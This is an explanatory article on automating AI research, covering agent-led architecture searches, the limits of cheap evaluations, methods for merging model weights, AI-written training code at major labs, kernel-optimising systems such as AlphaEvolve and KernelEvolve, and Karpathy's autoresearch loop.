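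The function σ compresses large improvements so that no single number dominates. The judge, another language model, rates qualities such as elegance and novelty. As the measured improvements leveled off under σ, the judge's ratings had more influence on which designs survived.

A language model classified 51.7% of the design ideas as coming from the research literature, 38.2% from the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% from original thinking. Among the 105 successful designs, the share classified as original was 6.6%. Xu and colleagues consider this reliance on known ideas appropriate in such a specialized field.

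Several projects have followed. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same architecture results as part of a broader system that also improves training data and learning algorithms. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, and only 80 rounds of research. It searches with models of about 150 million parameters, and it trains designs that need more compute per token on fewer tokens, which corrects the unequal comparison in ASI-Arch.

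*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) combines the old and new approaches. A language model designs a starting architecture and a set of possible changes, so people no longer have to list the options, and a conventional program searches through those changes.

Agents can sometimes find something new even when they choose from a fixed set of options. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments in which two agents chose from 108,000 configurations for detecting collisions in dashcam video. The agents found an effective pairing of existing components that no person had proposed. After 50 experiments, their search had reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

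In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), agents working on language models produced 32 distinct findings, 20 of which improved the model during the search. One was a transformer that passes text through the same layers repeatedly, with separate learned adjustments for each pass. Many of the findings are based on principles that human researchers were already exploring, though the technical details often differ.

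An open-ended search can still get stuck. Safdar and Saadeldin had one agent run about 100 experiments on an image model over ten weeks. One early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on a small-image benchmark, and dozens of later ideas achieved little. The agent had to undo any change that didn't immediately beat the best result so far, so it could not keep a change that would have helped only after a second one.

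Progress resumed after people gave the agent access to research papers, although they changed other things at the same time. They later suggested five directions as examples, and the agent tried versions of all five.

### What cheap estimates miss

At MiniMax, people chose the attention design for the M2 model by comparing alternatives. The company's earlier design, a hybrid of linear and full attention, had a weakness that MMLU, math problems and even a long-text test had missed. For M2, the team also tried hybrids with sliding windows, in which some layers see only the most recent tokens. It continued pretraining several versions for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, far more than a typical proxy run uses.

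| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Math problems | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation using material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

An automated search that scored designs on the first three tests would detect no harm from sliding windows and, if it had to meet a speed requirement, would use them wherever it could. A person who looked only at those tests would make the same mistake, but a search program makes it systematically because it selects the designs that save the most without lowering the score. Trying more candidates can make this worse. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem with data mixtures, where the top mixture ranked first partly because of prediction errors.

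In its work on gpt-oss-120B, NVIDIA compared two scores that Puzzle could use to choose which 12 of the 18 layers with full attention would keep it. Puzzle's standard score measures how much a replacement changes the model's internal signals just before it predicts the next token, and most of those predictions depend on nearby text. The new score was based on a long-text reasoning test. The design chosen with the standard score got 17% on the long-text test, and the design chosen with the new score got 37%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they were almost equal, at 79.26% and 79.40%.

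Part of that 20-point gap may come from choosing and judging the layers with the same test. The better score didn't remove the problem, since the finished model got 42.25% on the long-text test at the high reasoning setting, against 48.75% for its parent.

MiniMax also built tests that take less computing to check for the weaknesses it had found. It calls the connection between these tests and real performance "fragile" because the connection may not hold for larger models or new kinds of tasks. Harder tasks also take much more computing to evaluate reliably. This helps explain why the searches behind released models stay close to a trained parent or use models small enough to test directly. A search for a new frontier architecture can do neither, so it has to rely on small runs to predict the behavior of a model hundreds of times larger.

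MiniMax kept full attention in every layer of M2, but other developers have released large hybrids. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 59 model releases, reports that Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. Step-3.7-Flash uses three sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. MiniMax chose full attention partly because the software for running the alternatives was immature, and it expects more efficient attention to become more relevant as texts get longer.

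## Making new models by merging existing ones

Searches over training settings and architectures need training runs to produce their candidates. Merging needs almost none. In the simplest version, a program takes a weighted average of existing models' weights:

θ_new = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + c_Kθ_K

Here θ₁ to θ_K are the full lists of weights of K models with the same architecture. The coefficients c₁ to c_K set each model's share and add up to 1. Developers who fine-tuned a model with several settings used to keep the best resulting model and discard the rest. *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging the weights of the resulting models often produces a better model than keeping only the best one.

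### Why a shared ancestor matters

Averaging the weights of two working networks can easily produce one that doesn't work, because networks that do the same thing may have their weights in different places. The units in a layer have no fixed order, so swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. Suppose two units in one network have input weights of 1 and −1, and a second network has the same units in the opposite order, with weights of −1 and 1. The two networks behave identically, but their average has weights of 0 and 0, so neither unit responds to its input.

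Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with their units arranged differently. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which averaging networks with entirely separate training histories caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) tries to solve this by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. However, *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found that the method reduced performance much more than *Git Re-Basin* had reported.

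Models fine-tuned from the same base start with their units in the same order, so each weight usually keeps a similar role in all of them. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes a test for whether two networks are compatible. It mixes them in every proportion from 0% to 100% and measures

error barrier = highest error of any mixture − average error of the two networks

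If the barrier is about zero, averaging does no harm.

Averaging can also improve on the original models. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, explain this by treating the loss near a good solution θ* as a bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ = θ − θ* is the model's distance from the bottom of the bowl in each direction, and H describes how steep the sides are. For two models in the same bowl, it follows that

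average loss of the two − loss of their average = ⅛ (δ₁ − δ₂)ᵀH(δ₁ − δ₂)

If two models lie in the same bowl-shaped region of the loss, averaging their weights produces a model that does at least as well as the two do on average. The merged model beats the better of the two if enough of their errors cancel out. For example, if the best value of a weight is 5 and the two models have 4 and 6.5, their average of 5.25 is closer than either. This guarantee doesn't hold if the models lie in separate low-loss regions, because their average may fall in the high-loss area between them.

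### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

A *task vector* is the change that fine-tuning made to a model, which is its fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) adds these vectors to combine skills:

τ_k = θ_k − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Kτ_K

The numbers λ₁ to λ_K set how strongly to apply each change. They don't have to add up to 1, and a negative value moves the model away from a task.

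The changes can interfere with one another. Yadav and colleagues' TIES method deals with this in three steps. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, often the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the changes from all the models to decide whether the weight should go up or down. Finally, it averages only the changes that go in that direction, ignoring zeros, and adds a scaled version of the result to the base model.

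The table shows the effect on two weights, with λ = 0.5 and no trimming.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics model | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Code model | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.4 | 0 |
| Code task vector | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Base plus half of each task vector | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Base plus half of the TIES result | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The two models change the first weight in opposite directions. Under simple addition, the code model's −0.2 cancels half of the mathematics model's +0.4. TIES drops the −0.2 because the total change is positive, leaving the full +0.4 before scaling.

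*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduces DARE, which randomly removes some of the changes. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected change stays the same. With p = 0.5, the mathematics model's +0.4 becomes either 0 or +0.8. Even with 90% of the changes removed, a model's internal representations of text remained very similar to the originals (above 0.95 out of 1). If two models each lost 90% of their changes, only about 1% of the weights would be changed in both, so the models would rarely conflict. People often use DARE and TIES together.

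These methods reduce the damage from merging but don't eliminate it. In one of Yadav and colleagues' tests on a language model, plain averaging scored 59.6, adding task vectors 73.3 and TIES 76.9. A single model trained on all the tasks scored 88.1.

### Evolutionary merging

Someone still has to choose the coefficients, and hobbyists who merged public models did this mostly by intuition. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They wanted a model that could solve math problems in Japanese, so they picked one Japanese model and two English math models, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base, and chose to combine them with DARE and TIES.

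Their program described each candidate with six numbers, two for each source model. One number set how many of the model's changes to keep, and the other set how strongly to apply them. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES then searched for good values:

1. It drew a small group of candidates, nine under the team's formula, from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess.
2. The program built each merged model and had it answer 1,069 math problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.
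3. The algorithm moved its best guess toward the candidates that scored well, adjusted how widely to search, and drew a new group.

After 1,000 candidates, the team kept the one with the highest score and tested it on 250 other problems.

A second search changed the order of the layers without changing their weights. Two 32-layer models have 64 layers between them, which can be arranged in far too many sequences to search. The program therefore listed the 64 layers in order three times, giving 192 slots, and searched over which slots to switch on. It also adjusted the numbers that rescale the signal between layers that were not originally adjacent. This search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates and could produce architectures that no person had designed.

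| Model | Japanese math (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese source model | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| First math source model | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Second math source model | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE and TIES with standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Search over weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Search over layer order | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The search over weights improved on the standard settings by almost 17 points. It also beat fine-tuning any of the source models on the same 1,069 problems, which reached 43.2% at best. The coefficients scaling the models' changes added up to almost 2, so the best recipe amplified those changes instead of averaging them.

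The search over layer order achieved much less on its own. Adding it to the other search raised the math score by about three points but lowered the general Japanese score by more than four. The layer-order results are slightly inflated, because the team tried the source models in every order and reported the best scores.

In a later experiment with 13-billion-parameter models, the search skipped layer 30 of the math model. Removing that layer from the original model, without any merging, raised its score from 8% to 10%, so part of the benefit came from dropping a layer that was unhelpful for the task.

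The choice of source models mattered, though a few bad ones did little harm. When Akiba and colleagues added four unrelated models, such as German and biomedical ones, the score fell from 50.0% to 48.4%. With eight, it fell to 40.8%.

Later work has mostly tried to make the search more efficient. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimization needs far fewer evaluations than evolution to find coefficients that are about as good, but that it works poorly for layer order. *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026) points out that researchers had not formally analyzed the layer-order problem, which made it hard to choose a suitable algorithm. *EvoGM* (2026) replaces random variation with a trained generator that proposes the merges, and the best merged models become the parents of the next round.

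An elaborate search may not be necessary when a merge has only a few coefficients. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) merged models that find relevant medical texts, and compared the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES with a random search that tried 10 settings. Neither method was consistently better.

AI agents can also decide to merge models. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a 9-billion-parameter model at tasks such as using a computer terminal. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained two versions that each solved 10 of 50 validation tasks. It then merged them in proportions of 25% and 75%, and the result solved 12. A merge of 30% and 70% solved only 5, though the difference may be partly noise, since the model attempted each task only once. The agent submitted the first merge, which scored 13.5% on a hidden test, compared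 with 8.9% for the original model. People had supplied the base model and the data, but the agent chose which versions to merge and in what proportions.

### Averaging checkpoints from one run

AI companies use merging in their own pipelines, although they usually choose the coefficients in simpler ways. One common technique averages checkpoints from a single training run. While the learning rate stays high, the weights fluctuate around a good solution, and averaging cancels some of that movement.

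*WSM* (2025) shows that this has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Suppose that training starts at θ₀, makes updates u₁, u₂ and u₃, and saves a checkpoint after each one. The average of the three checkpoints is

θ₀ + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃

Later updates count for less, much as they would if the learning rate had fallen steadily. The match isn't exact, because a lower learning rate would also have changed the weights used to compute the later updates.

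Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance tested checkpoint averaging on models with up to 200 billion parameters. Averaging raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6. In another experiment, the team split a training run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch kept a constant learning rate and the other lowered it. After another 250 billion tokens, the averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch performed about as well as the other branch. Developers can therefore estimate how well a model would perform after its learning rate decays without running the decay.

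ByteDance's researchers used a fixed rule instead of running a search for each model. They averaged 10 checkpoints equally and spaced them further apart for larger models, from about 4 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model to about 80 billion for a 100-billion-parameter one. Giving recent checkpoints more weight helped early in training but made little difference later, which may be why automated searches for the best weighting gain so little. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) reports that choosing the weighting with software for two 7-billion-parameter models gained about half a point over the best alternative.

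Merging can also rescue a failed training run. The ByteDance team deliberately trained a small model with a learning rate so high that training collapsed. When they restarted from the average of three checkpoints saved before the collapse, training continued past the point of failure.

NVIDIA used checkpoint averaging throughout the pretraining of a 120-billion-parameter model, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). People chose a formula for the averaging coefficients and three windows to average over, which were the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, the team could test the three resulting merges and keep the one with the highest average score on 12 benchmarks. While the learning rate was constant, the best merge scored two to four points higher than the unmerged checkpoint. Some of that gain may come from using the same benchmarks both to pick the best merge and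 to measure the improvement.

NVIDIA estimates that tracking progress with merged checkpoints could save about 16% of the pretraining compute, because it replaces separate runs that lower the learning rate only to measure the model's quality. The merged checkpoints' advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the run, after the learning rate had decayed. Even so, NVIDIA chose a merge over the last 500 billion tokens as the base model for post-training.

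SK Telecom also released a merged base model, which the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as an average of the last six checkpoints, weighted toward recent ones by a fixed formula. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested many such merges, found none that was better in all respects, and kept the unmerged checkpoint.

### Combining separately trained models

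Developers also merge models from parallel runs. For Llama 3, Meta averaged models trained with different data or hyperparameters at each stage of post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In *Limite 1B* (2026), developers trained three copies of a small model with different data orders and learning rates, then averaged them equally. The averaged model beat all three on a math test. However, averaging doesn't reliably improve results. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that averaging runs of the same recipe in 11 combinations produced no measurable gain on 743 test questions.

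Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, made merging central to its 111-billion-parameter Command A. *Command A* (2025) explains that separate teams trained expert models in areas such as code, math, safety and long documents, and that each team could choose its own data and hyperparameters. All the experts started from the same instruction-following model, which kept them compatible. Cohere fine-tuned the first set of experts on examples and merged them. It then trained a second set from the merged model with preference data and merged those too.

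Staff and software both helped choose the coefficients, which set each expert's share of the merged model. When a merged model was weak in one area, staff gave that area's expert a larger share. A program also tried small changes to each expert's share around the current best merge. Raising an expert's share usually helped in its own area, but the harm to other areas was much harder to predict. More complex methods, including task vectors, did not significantly improve on a plain weighted average.

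Cohere also merged the experts while leaving out one at a time, to find any that were harming the others. Even small differences in style or formatting could cause a conflict. The teams therefore added some data from other areas to each expert's training, and found that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as strong as possible. After merging, Cohere trained the model further to repair defects and bring its answers closer to what people prefer.

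Two projects set their coefficients in other ways. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's internal model that combines three experts from separate reinforcement-learning runs. The developers merged them with SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and used a grid search to choose the coefficients. For *Occamy-1.0* (2026), developers compared SLERP with an equal average of two experts and picked the average, which did better on a test of tool use.

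Some large developers combine experts through training instead of merging their weights. DeepSeek's V4 models use on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant expert would have given. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this avoids the loss of performance that merging weights often causes. However, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that, across four models, on-policy distillation had no consistent advantage over a simpler form of distillation that trains on existing answers. It describes merging weights as a viable, cheaper alternative whose results depend on the model's size and the mix of tasks.

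### Evaluation becomes the main cost

Merging makes it very easy to produce new variants. With six experts and coefficients in steps of 10%, there are 3,003 weighted averages, and computing each one takes only a multiplication and an addition for every weight in every expert. NVIDIA's run saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens, so testing three windows each time could yield up to 3,000 merged models from one 25-trillion-token run, with people designing only the windows and the formula behind them.

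Testing merged models takes far more compute than merging them. Sakana's search over weights had to generate more than a million answers to compare 1,000 candidates on 1,069 problems. Cohere used 500 metrics to guide its final model, and *Command A* identifies evaluation as a significant bottleneck. If Cohere had measured all 3,003 combinations of six experts on every metric, it would have needed about 1.5 million scores.

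A search that compares so many models on one test can also overfit that test. Akiba and colleagues describe an extreme case, a public experiment called Automerger. It picked two models at random from the top 20 on a public leaderboard and merged them with random settings. If the new model scored well enough, it joined the leaderboard and could be used in later merges. Akiba and colleagues predicted that the resulting models would overfit the leaderboard's tests. Automerger's creator acknowledged that the aim was less to make better models than to collect data about merging.

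Keeping separate problems for the final test helps, as long as the source models haven't seen the problems used in the search. The Sakana team first considered scoring its candidates on the training problems from a standard math dataset. The public math models had already trained on those problems, which made their scores unreliable, so the team had to translate a different set. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), a study of how to choose checkpoints for averaging, recommends that researchers record every number of checkpoints they tried averaging and which held-out data they used to choose.

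## Training code written by AI

Most of the search programs described so far choose settings, layers or merging coefficients, while engineers write the software that turns those choices into training runs. AI models now write much of that software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

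AI's share of the lines shows who wrote the code, but a person may still have decided everything the code does. The share also covers all kinds of software, only some of which affects how a model turns out.

### What the published shares count

Anthropic's 80% figure is a share of merged lines, meaning lines that the company accepted into the shared code it runs in production. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking software misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not credited to Claude include files that other programs generated.

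The choice between the two counts matters for model variants because a count of merged lines misses some of the code that produces them. For example, a researcher may try a new loss function in a private copy of the training code and delete it when it fails.

The same ambiguity caused a dispute in 2025. In March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later called this "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputed the claim. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines on average, with a minority of teams near 90%. Counting all useful code, including scripts that run only once,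 would bring the company's average closer to 90%.

Claims that AI writes 100% of code come from individual engineers. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, and that the figure for the rest of Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon claimed 100% for their own work. OpenAI's published figure of 99% is the share of AI-generated text that its engineers produce with its coding agent, Codex, instead of ChatGPT. It does not measure how much of their code AI writes.

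The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year. The exact wording of Google's claim, quoted in Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*, is that the code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers".

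| Company | Date | AI-written share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Redwood Research estimate) | Late 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines |
| Anthropic (one engineer) | January 2026 | 100% | That engineer's own code |
| Anthropic (spokesperson) | January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approved |

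By October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the percentage of code written by AI meaningful, because AI influenced nearly every line the company shipped. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports the measures he prefers. In the four weeks after Google gave its engineers a coding agent called Argon, the engineers submitted 30% more code changes and had to reverse about a third fewer. Those four weeks don't show how much of the improvement came from the agent, or whether it will last.

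### More code does not mean equally more progress

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI raised their output about fourfold, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

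Redwood Research had explained that the gap could be large because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises the AI-written share much more than useful output. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Thomas Kwa of METR reached a higher estimate in July 2026, after Anthropic published its eightfold figure. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, such an increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

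Epoch AI estimated how long the work of 41 main contributors to Codex's public code would have taken without AI, using three language models to judge each merged change. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors did more in a day than an experienced engineer could do in 24 hours without AI on an estimated 2% of their working days. A year later, the share was 8%. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

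In one example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Without Claude, however, the company would probably not have done the work at all, so the fixes were valuable but did not save Anthropic four years of planned work.

The Codex figures have a further limitation here. Codex is a scaffold, so changes to its code do not produce new variants.

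METR compared self-reported productivity with the pace of model improvement in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. Staff using the company's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

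### Which code changes the model

None of these company-wide shares separates code that changes the trained model from code that only makes training faster or more reliable.

| Code | What a change to it does |
|---|---|
| Loss function | Changes which errors training penalizes, and how much |
| Optimizer | Changes how errors turn into weight updates |
| Data filter | Changes which text the model learns from |
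| Reward program | Changes which answers reinforcement learning encourages |
| Kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a chip) | Performs the same calculation faster |
| Data loader | Delivers the same text to the processors faster |
| Restart code | Resumes a run from a checkpoint after a crash |

Changes to the first four create new variants, but changes to the last three should not. An engineer can check this by running the old and new code on the same data from the same starting weights and comparing the results.

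The results may still differ slightly because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the answer is 101. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so it can change the final weights without making a new variant, much as repeat runs of one recipe do.

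Some changes belong in both groups. SK Telecom, for example, enlarged its batch size to make better use of its processors, which also changed the training recipe. An error can also produce a different model, such as when a new kernel skips part of a calculation.

### Writing a change and designing it

AI can write every line of a change that a person designed. Suppose a researcher wants the learning rate to stay at its peak, α, for the first 80% of a run and then fall in a straight line to zero. For a run of T steps, the rate at step t is

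s(t) = α, for t ≤ 0.8T

s(t) = α · (T − t)/(0.2T), for t > 0.8T

The researcher gives these two lines to an agent, which writes the function, adds the option to the configuration file, writes tests, launches the run and plots the loss. AI has written all the code, but the researcher chose the shape of the schedule, the 80% point and the final value of zero, so the new model is a variant that a person designed.

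Software can also choose the settings of every variant when AI has written none of the code. For example, an engineer might write a short program by hand that draws 81 random configurations and trains a model with each. The share of code that AI writes and the share of variants that software designs can therefore vary independently.

Real requests are often less complete than the one above. If the researcher asks only for a learning rate that falls near the end of training, the agent has to decide when the fall begins and how steep it is, and those details are machine-proposed changes. Requests like this are becoming more common. Anthropic reports that in engineering work people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged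 whether it had succeeded. OpenAI reports that its agents write a great deal of research and infrastructure code but do very little high-level planning.

Someone also has to check that the code matches the design. An error in a loss function may not crash the run, so the researcher could mistake the effect of a bug for the effect of the idea being tested. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

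### Making training code faster

Speeding up training code suits automation well. A program can measure the running time within minutes and check that the output is still correct, so an agent can try many versions without a person judging them.

Anthropic tests every Claude model it releases on how much it can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

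Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much the starting code matters. Its contributors made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours of work on each 1% gain. Making code 4 times as fast takes about 139 successive 1% gains, or roughly 2,200 hours at that rate. In Anthropic's test, the same speedup takes four to eight hours. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but that uncertainty can't explain so large a difference, so Anthropic's starting code must leave many easy improvements.

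METR also had six AI models try to improve the speedrun's 78th record, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The speedrun is a broader task than Anthropic's test, because contributors can change the optimizer or the learning rate as well as the kernels.

#### AlphaEvolve

Google has used AI-written code to speed up the training of its Gemini models. Google DeepMind's paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose edits to a program and an automatic test scores each version. The system stores high-scoring versions in a database and uses them to prompt the models for further edits. People supply the starting program and the test.

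One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplies large matrices. The matrices don't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles and processes one at a time. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, then used half for the search and kept the other half for testing.

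The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The difference between those numbers follows from Amdahl's law. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

new total time / old total time = (1 − f) + f/s

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of that time. Even a kernel that took no time could therefore have saved only about 5%. On a training run as large as Gemini's, 1% is still a lot of computing. The tile size affects how the chip organizes the multiplication, not what it is meant to compute, so this change reduced training time without redesigning the model.

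#### KernelEvolve

Meta has a similar system, KernelEvolve, which writes whole kernels. The company runs its models on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, CPUs and several generations of its own MTIA chips. A kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another or fail to run. Meta needs thousands of kernels to cover its chips, models and operations, more than its experts can tune by hand.

An engineer chooses the operation, the chip and the performance goal. KernelEvolve then works in a loop:

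1. It retrieves documents about the chip and notes from earlier searches.
2. A language model writes several candidate kernels.
3. Testing software compares each kernel's output with that of a trusted version and measures its speed. It also finds what is slowing the kernel down, such as waiting for memory.
4. A search program selects promising candidates and asks the language model for new versions based on the test results.
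5. The loop ends when a kernel reaches the goal, the budget runs out or progress stalls.

The search program arranges the candidates in a tree, where each new version branches from an earlier one. It can show the language model the history of one branch, so that the model refines a good idea, or the results of neighboring branches, so that the model can combine their strengths. It can also show no history, which helps when every version in a branch shares the same weakness. Safdar and Saadeldin's architecture agent had this problem when it could only build on its best result.

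The retrieved documents matter most for MTIA chips, which are proprietary, so public language models were never trained on code for them. KernelEvolve puts the manuals and instruction lists in the prompt and records successful techniques in its notes for later searches.

On KernelBench, a public set of 250 problems, all of KernelEvolve's kernels were correct and faster than the reference versions. In production, its kernels raised the training throughput of an advertising model on MTIA chips by more than 25%. They also raised the throughput of another advertising model on NVIDIA processors by more than 60%, but that gain was in running the finished model, not in training it. Meta says the searches take hours, whereas experts needed weeks.

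KernelEvolve also contributes more directly to new variants. Meta uses the records of KernelEvolve's searches to train smaller models that write kernels, with reinforcement learning that rewards measured speed. The searches were originally a way to run existing models faster.

### More variants from the same computing power

Faster training code lets a developer train more variants even if the code has no part in designing them. With a computing budget C and a cost of c per run, a developer can afford

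n = C/c

runs. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving would turn 1,000 runs into about 1,010 if it applied to all of them. A 25% gain in throughput, like the one on Meta's advertising model, would turn 1,000 into 1,250.

AI-written code can also let more training jobs finish by preventing failures. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, none of which Claude had designed. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days.

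Faster training code can also raise the share of variants that software designs. Suppose a team's researchers can design 50 variants a week, its processors can train 100 small models in that time, and a search program designs the other 50. If the training code becomes twice as fast, the processors can train 200 models a week, but the researchers still design only 50. The program then designs the other 150, or 75%, although neither the researchers nor the program has become better at designing models.

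That shift depends on how the developer uses the computing power it saves. If it trained each model on more text, or trained one larger model, the number of variants would stay the same.

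## Agents that run the cycle of editing, training and testing

When a research agent runs a loop like AlphaEvolve's on a training recipe, most of the edits it tests produce new model variants. The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026.

### How autoresearch works

The project has three main files. The first prepares the text and measures validation loss, and the agent is not allowed to change it. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. The third is a page of plain-text instructions that a person writes. The default model has about 50 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor.

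VibeCodeHQ lists the steps in the instructions. The agent first reads the files, starts a log of results, and trains the unmodified program to get a baseline. It then repeats this cycle:

1. It reads the current code and the past results.
2. It makes one change to the training program and saves the new version.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads the validation loss and the peak memory use from the output.
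5. If the loss is lower than the best so far, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
6. It logs the result and starts again.

The program measures the loss in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of the validation text, and B is the length of that text in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps comparisons fair between models with different vocabularies, as Garry's List explains.

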